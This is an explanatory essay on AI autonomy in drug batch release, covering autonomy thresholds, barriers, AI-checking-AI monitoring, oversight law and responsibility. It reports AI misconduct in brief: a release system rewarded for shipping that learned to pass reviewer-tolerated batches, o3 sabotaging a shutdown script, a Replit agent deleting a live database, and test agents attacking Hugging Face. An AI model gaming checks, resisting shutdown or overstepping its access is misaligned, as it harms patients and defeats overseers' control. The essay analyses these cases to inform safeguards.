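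The same inequality can give the threshold that Armesto and Kolb leave open. If meeting the four conditions means that the batch is sound, the system should act alone only when the probability that all four are met is at least 1 − C/(cL). That threshold is 99.995% with the 80% reviewer and 99.96% with the 10% reviewer, so the plant's system, at 99.98%, could act alone only with the 10% reviewer.

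### What the calculation leaves out

The estimate of p comes from tests, so it is wrong if the system behaves differently when nobody is checking. For example, the system that the plant had rewarded for shipping on time released 8 defective batches a year, so p was 0.008, 40 times the plant's estimate. A larger p normally makes review more valuable, but this system had learned to pass the batches that reviewers tend to accept, so c might be close to zero. If so, more review would do little good, and the plant would need a different kind of check.

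The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, but patients suffer the injuries while the company pays for the review. If the company expected to pay only $5 million of the $50 million, the good reviewer would be worth only $800 a batch to it, and it would save money by removing her. A regulator should require the company to use the full $50 million in its calculation.

The rule also gives no extra weight to irreversible harm. It counts a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $50 million as equal to a certain bill of $10,000. But if the plant drops a review and later reinstates it, that won't bring back a patient who has died. This is a reason to keep the review in close cases, especially while the evidence is thin.

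Finally, a review stops errors and also shows staff how often the system is wrong. They lose that information when the plant ends the review. Reviewing a random tenth of the batches would cost about $200,000 a year instead of $2 million and would still provide some of it, though a faulty batch that the system had missed would appear in the sample only about once every 50 years. Staff would learn more from planted errors and thorough retests of stored samples.

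### When should autonomy go down?

Evidence supports a level of autonomy only for the model, inputs and setting it came from. The plant should write down in advance which changes would lower the level:

| Trigger | What it puts in doubt | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| **A model update or a new tool** | Every earlier test of the system | Require human approval until the new version passes the same tests |
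| **Drift in materials, records or results** | Whether the tests covered today's batches | Send unfamiliar batches to a reviewer and retest |
| **A new site or product** | Whether the evidence applies there at all | Start at the lowest level there, and leave other sites alone |
| **A near miss** | The estimated miss rate | Require approval for similar batches and recheck recent releases |
| **A failure of the monitoring** | Whether anyone would notice an error | Stop automatic release until the monitoring works |

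Drift needs a numerical threshold, or staff will argue each time about whether it has occurred. Suppose the system normally holds back 4% of batches. The chance that it would clear 100 in a row is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or just under 2%. If the plant checked each block of 100 batches and required human approval whenever the system had held back none, it would have a false alarm about once every six years. False alarms that rare are worth accepting in order to notice within a few months that the system has stopped finding defects.

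It is easy to learn nothing from a near miss because nobody got hurt. The Lion Air crew that overcame MCAS landed safely, and the same aircraft took off the next day with the fault still there. If a plant finds a defective batch in storage after the system cleared it, the plant should treat this as a system failure, even if no patient received a dose.

Under Weber and Taneja's rule, software lowers the level of autonomy automatically, but only a person can raise it. This seems right for drug release, because waiting for a manager to agree to a reduction gives errors time to accumulate, and the manager may be under pressure to ship. Utah's agreement lets the state demand a corrective plan, order changes or end the pilot, but it sets no error rate at which physicians would automatically go back to reviewing renewals in advance.

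Lowering an AI system's autonomy works only if people are ready to take over. A plant that dismissed its reviewers after raising the system's autonomy could not suddenly have people check 19 batches a week, and any reviewers who remained might be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. The plant would have to either stop shipments or trust a system it had just found reason to doubt. Some of the savings from autonomy therefore have to go towards keeping trained reviewers.

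### Should any system reach the top level?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) argue against building fully autonomous agents in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code without limits set in advance. They compare systems at increasing levels of autonomy and find that risks to people grow as users give up control, particularly risks to safety, security and privacy. An agent that can act on its mistakes does more damage than one that can only state them, and an agent with access to more systems gives an attacker more to exploit.

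Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1980 incident in which American warning computers falsely indicated a huge Soviet missile attack. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They favour systems with partial autonomy in which people keep meaningful control.

One reply is that keeping a person in control also causes harm. Someone with diabetes can't approve an insulin adjustment every few minutes all night. In the eye-screening trial described earlier, most patients referred to a doctor had still not been examined after six months. Doctronic argues in its proposal to Utah that all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and that patients who can't get a renewal go without their medicine. People also make mistakes. Feng and colleagues note that a person who intervenes in a very complex task without understanding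 it may make an agent's results worse, although they accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

These examples are good arguments for letting narrow systems act alone, but they don't rebut Mitchell and colleagues. An insulin pump can't rewrite its own software or decide to order supplies, so it isn't fully autonomous in their sense. For an agent without fixed limits, nobody can list the situations to test, and none of the graded schemes described here would produce enough evidence to approve it. Delay also does much less harm in batch release than in insulin dosing, because a batch can usually wait.

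Another worry is that commercial pressure will lead to autonomy levels being raised but never lowered, because raising a level saves money and lowering it immediately costs money. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as "an ideal starting point" and says the system could also manage chronic conditions. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes large changes to an approved tool with much less scrutiny than it first faced. By October, Utah's experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

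More pilots don't necessarily mean more autonomy in each one, and levels don't always rise. ExxonMobil holds two systems below their capability, and Utah's officials said they were not rushing to make Doctronic's system less cautious. But the same organisations could reverse these choices when a budget is tight. The plant could make that harder by fixing the pass marks before a trial starts and by letting only the quality unit raise a level, not the managers who gain from the savings. Drug makers already separate these roles for batches, which the production department makes but can't release.

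## What limits the damage when a wrong action gets through?

A *barrier* is any check or physical limit that can stop a wrong action or contain its effects. A firm can place several barriers between an AI system and a patient, so that an error does harm only if it gets past all of them. But extra barriers add little protection if the same cause can defeat them all. Outside auditors and regulators have also begun to check AI developers, though most can report problems but not stop them.

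### Seven barriers

The barriers below are in the order in which they act, from the moment a system issues a command until after the product has reached patients:

| Barrier | In drug production | In another field |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard limit on commands** | A controller refuses any reactor temperature outside the approved range | A hospital's infusion pump refuses a dose above the pharmacist's limit |
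| **Separate interlock** | A second sensor cuts the heating if the reactor gets too hot | Railway equipment blocks a signal that would send two trains onto the same track |
| **Cap on rate or quantity** | A small feed pump adds an ingredient no faster than the cooling system can cope with | A stockbroker's system rejects orders above a set size |
| **Holding period** | A finished batch waits in quarantine | A UK bank can hold a payment for up to four business days if it suspects fraud |
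| **Independent second approval** | A second person verifies each ingredient added to a batch | Two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile |
| **Monitoring with automatic stop** | A tablet press stops after too many tablets need the wrong force | A stock exchange pauses trading in a share whose price moves too far |
| **Recall** | The firm traces a batch and asks for it back | A stock exchange cancels obviously mistaken trades |

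A hard limit works because the system cannot carry out the forbidden command. At the hypothetical drug plant, the login for an agent that reviews batches could let it read records and write recommendations but not release batches. A written instruction not to release them would be much weaker, as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database showed.

US stockbrokers have had to use hard limits since 2011. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires them to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, and to block any order that would exceed a preset financial limit or appears to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. The broker Knight Capital had a limit of its own, but that limit could not block orders.

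An interlock can stop a command that the AI system is normally allowed to give but that is wrong in the circumstances. For example, the plant could set its label printer to print a shipping label only if the laboratory's database showed a pass for every required test. This check takes a few lines of fixed logic, which an engineer can test thoroughly, and it doesn't depend on how the AI system read the batch record. But it would not stop a batch with a defect that none of the tests covers.

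The plant could also cap releases at 25 batches a week, which would prevent faulty software from emptying the warehouse overnight. But a system that missed defects while releasing the normal 19 batches a week would never reach the cap, and that seems the more likely failure. Limiting how many batches share an untested risk would help more. When a new lot of an ingredient arrives, the plant could ship one batch made from it and hold the others until the laboratory had tested that batch more thoroughly than usual.

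A holding period helps only if the plant can learn something during it. Suppose the plant uses a stricter version of the drift alarm from the previous section and stops automatic release as soon as the system has cleared 100 batches in a row. If the system stopped finding defects, the alarm would come after about five weeks. If the plant shipped each batch at once, about two defective batches would have left by then. If it held every batch for six weeks, all 100 would still be in the warehouse. The plant would have to store about 115 extra batches, give up six weeks of shelf life, and handle a false alarm about every year and a half.

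When one person adds an ingredient to a batch, US drug rules already require another person to verify it. If automated equipment adds the ingredient, a person still has to verify it. This check is most useful when the verifier starts from different information, because people who see the system's answer first tend to miss its errors.

How well an automatic stop limits damage depends on how soon the error can be measured. A tablet press measures the force on each tablet as it forms, so it can stop within seconds. Evidence that the plant released a defective batch may take months to appear, so automatic stops are a weak barrier for release. The monitoring also has to be switched on, and OpenAI's was off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

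Recall is the last barrier and usually the weakest, because it cannot recover doses that patients have already taken. In 2018 drug firms in many countries recalled valsartan, a blood pressure medicine, after a probable carcinogen called NDMA was found in the active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer had changed its process in 2012, so some patients may have taken contaminated tablets for years. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, about one extra person would get cancer. Cancelling trades after a financial error is also an incomplete remedy. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

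### Barriers that fail together

Laboratory tests, batch reviews and inspections all missed the NDMA in valsartan because nobody expected it, so nobody tested for it. Three checks that miss the same problems protect patients little better than one.

If three barriers each fail to stop 1 error in 10, and they fail independently, 1 in 1,000 errors gets past all three (0.1³).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. Each barrier fails for 1 error in 10, so the shared cause lets through 1 error in 100. For the other 99, the barriers fail independently with some probability q. Each barrier's overall failure rate is still 1 in 10, so:

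0.01 + 0.99q = 0.1, which gives q ≈ 0.091

The share of errors that gets past all three barriers is therefore:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

That is about 1 in 93, or nearly 11 times as many errors as before, and the shared cause accounts for almost all of them. If the plant's release system broke down and cleared all 20 defective batches a year, one would reach patients about every 50 years with three independent barriers, but about every five years with the shared cause.

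By the same formula, adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would reduce the share only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99, while halving the shared cause would reduce it to about 1 in 170. A fourth barrier that also fails 1 time in 10, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about 1 in 930.

Engineers call this the beta-factor model and have used it for nuclear plants since the 1970s. It is hard to know how many failures share a cause, and people tend to underestimate the number. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In 1,255 of a million test cases, two or more versions failed together, far more often than independent errors would explain, because students had made some of the same mistakes.

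### Can one AI model check another?

Having a second AI model check the first is cheap and fast, but the two models may well miss the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. The most accurate models did too, even if they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another supplier may not help much.

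Goel and colleagues reported a related problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models grading other models' answers favoured those whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies relied heavily on exam-style questions and tested models older than today's best, so their figures don't measure how often a second model would miss a defective batch. The findings are still good reasons not to assume that a second model's mistakes will be independent of the first's.

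The plant's release system misses an average of 0.2 defective batches a year. If a second model missed 10% of all defective batches, and its errors were independent of the first model's, the two together would miss 0.02 a year. But if the second model also missed half of the batches that got past the first, the two together would miss 0.1 a year, five times as many.

The plant could tell these cases apart only by testing the second model on defects the first had missed, and those are scarce. If the first model misses 1% of planted defects, it would take about 3,000 of them to produce 30 misses.

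A second model can still help. Anthropic's automatic checker, for example, blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. The plant could make the two models' errors less alike by giving the second model the raw laboratory data instead of the first model's summary. It could also ask the second model to look for reasons to hold the batch, without showing it the first model's decision. For checks that a fixed rule can do, such as comparing an impurity with its limit, the rule is better than either model.

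If the first model might be working against its instructions, a second copy is a particularly poor check, because it may have learned the same objective. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) instead used a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger one on programming tasks, and had people check the most suspicious results. The weaker model is worse at spotting subtle sabotage but less likely to take part in it.

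### When stopping does harm

A stop command often carries risk, because the process continues in some form after the software stops controlling it. Many safety plans overlook this. A chemical reactor, for example, can keep heating up if its cooling stops. In 2007 the cooling apparently failed during a reaction at T2 Laboratories in Florida, and the reactor exploded, killing four people.

Designers therefore have to choose a *safe state*, the condition in which a stopped system should leave everything it controls. For the reactor, this may mean shutting off the feed and heating while keeping the stirrer and cooling on. On a sterile filling line, operators should stop new vials from entering, keep the clean air flowing, and discard any vials left open. Cutting power to the whole line would also stop the air and could contaminate everything on it.

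Insulin pumps have the same problem. People who use one usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so they can become dangerously ill within hours if the pump stops. Control-IQ therefore returns to the wearer's preset background rate if it loses the glucose signal for too long. That rate may not be ideal, but it is usually much safer than no insulin.

Some systems have no single state that is safe in every situation. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its designers had intended it to pull over after a collision, which would be sensible after most minor crashes, but when it tried to do so it dragged her about 20 feet.

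People may also change their behaviour because they expect a stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading if prices fell 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt, though prices might have fallen sharply without the rule.

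A safe state is easier to design for the plant's release system because a batch in storage can usually wait, but waiting can still hurt patients if the medicine is scarce. When Hurricane Helene closed a Baxter factory in September 2024, the United States lost the source of about 60% of its intravenous fluids, and some hospitals postponed operations. A plant that makes a scarce medicine should decide in advance how much stock to keep and which batches people will review first if it has to stop the system.

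The stop also has to work without the AI system's cooperation. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs of an artificial test, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. A simple remedy is to let the plant cancel the system's login from a computer that the system cannot reach.

### Deliberate misuse

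The wrong actions discussed so far have been mistakes. A customer could also ask an automated laboratory to make something dangerous, and the system would then cause harm by filling the order correctly. The main safeguards are checking what the customer has ordered and who the customer is before anything ships.

US law already requires suppliers of listed chemicals used in making illegal drugs to identify their customers and report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and the EU has similar rules. They give little protection against harmful substances that aren't listed.

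Rules for synthetic DNA are less settled. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory.

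Screening can have shared weaknesses too, because many suppliers use the same few programs. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past some of these programs. After updates, the programs still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to be dangerous.

### What can outsiders enforce?

Regulators already oversee drug factories. A US firm that learns a batch of its approved drug on the market fails its specification must tell the FDA within three working days, whether a person or an AI system released the batch. Oversight of the companies that develop the AI models is much newer.

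The strongest US law so far is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one happened (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If people are in imminent danger, developers must tell the police or another safety authority within 24 hours. New York also allows 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days.

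The Act targets catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI system released one bad batch that killed ten patients, the incident would fall below that threshold.

A model deceiving its developer to escape oversight also counts as a critical incident if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, such deception counts only if it happens outside a controlled test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a developer might dispute whether a similar case would count. It would be hard to call a test controlled after the agents had broken into another company's systems, but the law would be better if it made this explicit.

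From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of such models, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Since each company sets the risk thresholds in its framework, it could presumably pass the audit by following an undemanding framework.

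Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. A company that skips an audit or hides an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company that needs an audit. Bad publicity may well matter more, because the company must publish a summary of the auditor's findings.

Other states are still working out how audits should operate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel at which the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state's lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said they first need to define what an audit would measure. This is a fair point, because without a clear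 standard an auditor can do little more than compare a company's practice with its promises.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than an annual auditor, but their powers come from an agreement with that company. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so Accenture will have a large business relationship with the company it evaluates.

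Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have office space, company computers and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

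These terms are better than many outside reviewers get. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR has the right to publish, which could embarrass Anthropic into delaying a dangerous model, but it cannot order a delay.

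The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but weaker. Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* calls it a nonbinding pledge.

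The companies have since agreed to deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the January date. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord provides no penalty if it hasn't.

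Congress could strengthen these arrangements or override some of them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would let stronger state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

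None of these measures lets an outside body keep an unsafe model off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power in June 2026, The Decoder reported. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would run mandatory tests, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. That power isn't enough if the agency doesn't see the relevant test results. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it never saw the simulator result that might have led it to do so.

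## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm?

When an AI system lets a defective batch of medicine through, responsibility belongs mainly to the people who decided what the system could do, knew its weaknesses or could have stopped the batch. As the system does more alone, responsibility shifts from reviewers to whoever gave the system its authority. Sometimes nobody deserves blame, but somebody should still explain what went wrong and compensate the patients.

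### Four questions after an accident

Suppose the hypothetical drug plant ships a batch that contains too much of a harmful impurity, and 40 patients fall ill. People who ask who is responsible may mean any of four things:

- Who caused the harm? The operator who dried the tablets, the software that cleared the batch and the driver who delivered it all played a part.
- Who is to blame? Only someone who did wrong without a good excuse, so probably not the driver.
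- Who has to explain it? The patients and the regulator can demand an account from the head of quality, even if she started the job last week.
- Who has to pay? Usually the company, which may owe compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can make several of these questions harder to answer. For example, a doctor who doesn't know why her software suggested a diagnosis can't explain it to the patient, even if the diagnosis is right. They also count the duty to prevent harm as a kind of responsibility, one that engineers may neglect if they think only about the technical benefits. Machines that don't learn can cause such problems too, and large bureaucracies caused them long before AI because so many people contribute to each decision.

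### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in the instructions what a machine will do, and a user who follows them takes over both control and responsibility. For example, you are at fault if you burn your house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

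Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's owner did not choose this behaviour, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

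Matthias argues that it is fair to blame people only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, and that nobody knows enough about a machine like this, or has enough control over it, to be blamed. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find another way to deal with the harm they do.

The second premise is the weaker one. The plant could use a model that does not change after testing, as the EU's draft Annex 22 would require, and Matthias's argument relies most on models that do change. Managers would still find the model's individual mistakes hard to predict, but they could know roughly how often it makes them. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic can't rule out an error. But people are often responsible for risks whose exact outcome they couldn't foresee. The owner of a dog that bites is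 to blame for letting it loose in a park, even without knowing whom it will bite. Likewise, a manager who knows that the system misses 1 defective batch in 100 is responsible for accepting that rate.

Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. In a 2016 paper on military robots, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued roughly that society can set a standard of reliability for such machines. If a machine falls short, the people who built or deployed it are to blame. If it meets the standard and still does harm, the harm results from a risk that society chose to accept.

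Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this underestimates how widely AI spreads control. An automated car may involve a driver, a car maker, two software companies, a regulator, and data from thousands of other drivers, and each party may have a genuine excuse for a crash. If enough people have excuses, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

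Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap are right about many cases. In most of the five failures described earlier, someone had a specific warning, so an apparent gap often disappears once investigators find out who knew what. But Simpson and Müller's answer requires an acceptable miss rate, and regulators have not set one for AI systems that help to release medicines.

### The moral crumple zone

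People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had very little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The operators did this because misleading information in the control room made them think there was too much water. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began.

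In 2009 an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish points out that US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for a flight, no matter how much of it the computers control.

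Responsibility was harder to assign when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified her, and Uber's set-up had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

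Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so she deserved some blame. But it was unfair that she alone faced criminal punishment, because Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly and had not made sure she was doing it.

Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. The public learned of its radiation overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the operators largely escaped blame. Defective medicines also tend to be discovered slowly, which may protect a drug plant's reviewer from blame. But the reviewer signed the release form and is the easiest person to find.

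### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that keeping a person in the loop, as an organisation might do to avoid both mistakes, is not enough, because that person's job may amount to pressing a button when a light comes on. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for such control.

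The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people behind it, and keep doing so when circumstances change. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The plant's system that learned to pass borderline batches also fails this condition, because it was following what reviewers tolerate instead of the release criteria.

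The second, *tracing*, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

Under this account, people can control a system without approving its individual actions, because a system that acts alone could still meet both conditions. Requiring a signature for every action wouldn't guarantee that the system met them. This seems right, and it explains why the reviewer in a moral crumple zone doesn't have meaningful control. However, the account leaves open how to divide responsibility when several people understand the system, and how reliably a system has to track their reasons. A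 company might also try to satisfy the tracing condition by giving somebody a title, which wouldn't help that person understand the system.

### Could the AI system itself be responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that only something that can be punished can be responsible, and that a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Christian List replied to arguments of this kind in 2021 by comparing AI systems with companies. A company has no feelings, yet people hold it responsible because it can form judgements, understand rules and act on them. A sufficiently advanced AI system might do the same.

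The disagreement is partly about what punishment is for. If punishment has to hurt, an AI system cannot be punished, and a company can be punished only through the people in it. If punishment only has to change behaviour, retraining an AI system might count. But a company also has money to compensate its victims and directors who can answer questions. An AI system has neither, so making it legally responsible today would mostly help its owner avoid paying compensation.

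When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

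Even if a future system could be responsible for its actions, that would not excuse the people who deployed it. A hospital that lets an unqualified surgeon operate is to blame for that decision, even though the surgeon is responsible for their own actions.

### A graded account

A better approach is to ask three questions about each party:

- *Authority*: what did they have the right to decide?
- *Knowledge*: what did they know, or could they have found out with reasonable effort?
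- *Power*: what could they actually have done to prevent the harm, given their time and tools?

A party deserves only as much blame as the weakest of the three allows. A reviewer with full authority to reject a batch deserves little blame if she couldn't have known it was defective. A laboratory chemist who knows about a defect but can't stop the batch has done her part once she reports it.

The second question includes what people could have found out, because otherwise ignorance would be the best defence. A plant that never measured how many errors its reviewer catches can't excuse itself by saying it thought she caught them all. The company also has to count as a party in its own right, with the combined knowledge of its staff. Otherwise it could escape blame by dividing the work so that no single employee knew enough.

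One party's blame for a harm need not reduce another's. If a developer hides a fault and a reviewer doesn't bother to read the record, the reviewer's laziness doesn't make the developer any less dishonest. Shares of compensation, however, must add up to a fixed total, because the patients should receive the full amount once. Much of the confusion about "shares" of responsibility comes from treating blame as a fixed total too.

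### One batch under three arrangements

A dryer stops for 40 minutes during production of one batch, and some damp tablets begin to break down into a harmful impurity. An operator notes the stoppage in the comments of the batch record. The laboratory happens to test tablets that dried properly. The release system clears the batch, because it is bad at interpreting written comments. The developer knew this and mentioned it deep in the manual. The plant's head of quality approved the system without reading that page or testing the system on comments.

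In the first arrangement, the system advises and a reviewer decides. In the second, the batch leaves after 24 hours unless a supervisor objects. In the third, the system releases the batch on its own, which current drug rules would not allow.

| | System advises | System acts under supervision | System acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer or supervisor** | High blame if she had time to read the record; low if the plant gave her only a summary | Low, unless something alerted her to this batch | None |
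| **Head of quality, who granted the authority** | Moderate; she skipped a test but kept another check | High; she relied on a weaker check | Highest; she removed the last check without testing the system |
| **Manufacturer** | Moderate; more if it rushed the reviewer | High, for accepting an untested arrangement | High, for the same reason and for breaking the rules |
| **Developer** | Low to moderate; it disclosed the fault, but not prominently | Moderate if it sold the system for this use | High if it sold the system for unsupervised release; low if it clearly warned against this |

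In the first arrangement, the reviewer could have read about the dryer. If she had two hours and the full record but read only the system's summary, she deserves much of the blame. If managers expected her to finish in ten minutes, most of that blame belongs to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still give her one duty, to check whether the set-up lets her do her job properly and object if it doesn't. The plant and the developer would have to make that check possible.

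When the system works under supervision, the reviewer can stop a batch but has no particular reason to open its record. The head of quality chose this arrangement, in which a batch proceeds unless the reviewer objects, so she needed better evidence that the system could work without careful review. When the system acts alone, there is no reviewer to blame, and the head of quality has only that evidence to justify her decision.

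The developer's share of responsibility depends on what it knew about the plant's plans. If it advertised the system as ready to release batches on its own, it should have disclosed the problem with comments prominently. If it told customers to have a person read every comment and the plant ignored this, responsibility shifts to the plant, as it does with Matthias's candle. A company that supplied only the underlying general-purpose language model would usually know even less about how the plant used it and deserve blame mainly for faults it had hidden.

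### When everyone acted reasonably

Now suppose nobody cut corners. The developer disclosed every weakness it had found, the plant tested the system thoroughly, and the reviewer read each record carefully. Even if the reviewer catches 80% of the system's misses, about one defective batch reaches patients every 25 years, and one does this year.

On the graded account, nobody is to blame for that batch. Everyone knew an error would happen eventually, but nobody could have known it would be this one, and the plant had taken reasonable steps to make errors rare. Some people will find this unsatisfying when 40 patients are ill, but insisting on a culprit would probably mean blaming the reviewer, who did her job well. So Matthias is right that harm can occur without anyone to blame, though this could also happen with two careful human reviewers and no learning machine.

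The other questions still have answers. The plant should explain to the patients what happened and what risk it had accepted. It should also investigate, because it now knows about a type of error it had not seen before. If the same error gets through again, the plant will have a much weaker excuse.

Matthias notes that society sometimes bears the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes or insurance. This is reasonable for his example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole, but less so for a drug company that chose the risk and earned money from it while the patients had no say. The plant should pay. At $50 million per defective batch, it would pay an average of $2 million a year, which would give it a reason to look for any improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents.

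### What the law does

The law on who pays is similar. In its warning letter to Purolea, whose owner blamed an AI agent for not telling her the rules, the FDA wrote that a firm is responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its agreements with contractors. Software is presumably no better an excuse than a contractor. American patients can generally claim compensation for a badly made drug without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer may then sue the AI's developer. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect such a suit to allege that the developer was careless, exaggerated what its tool could do, or sold a defective product.

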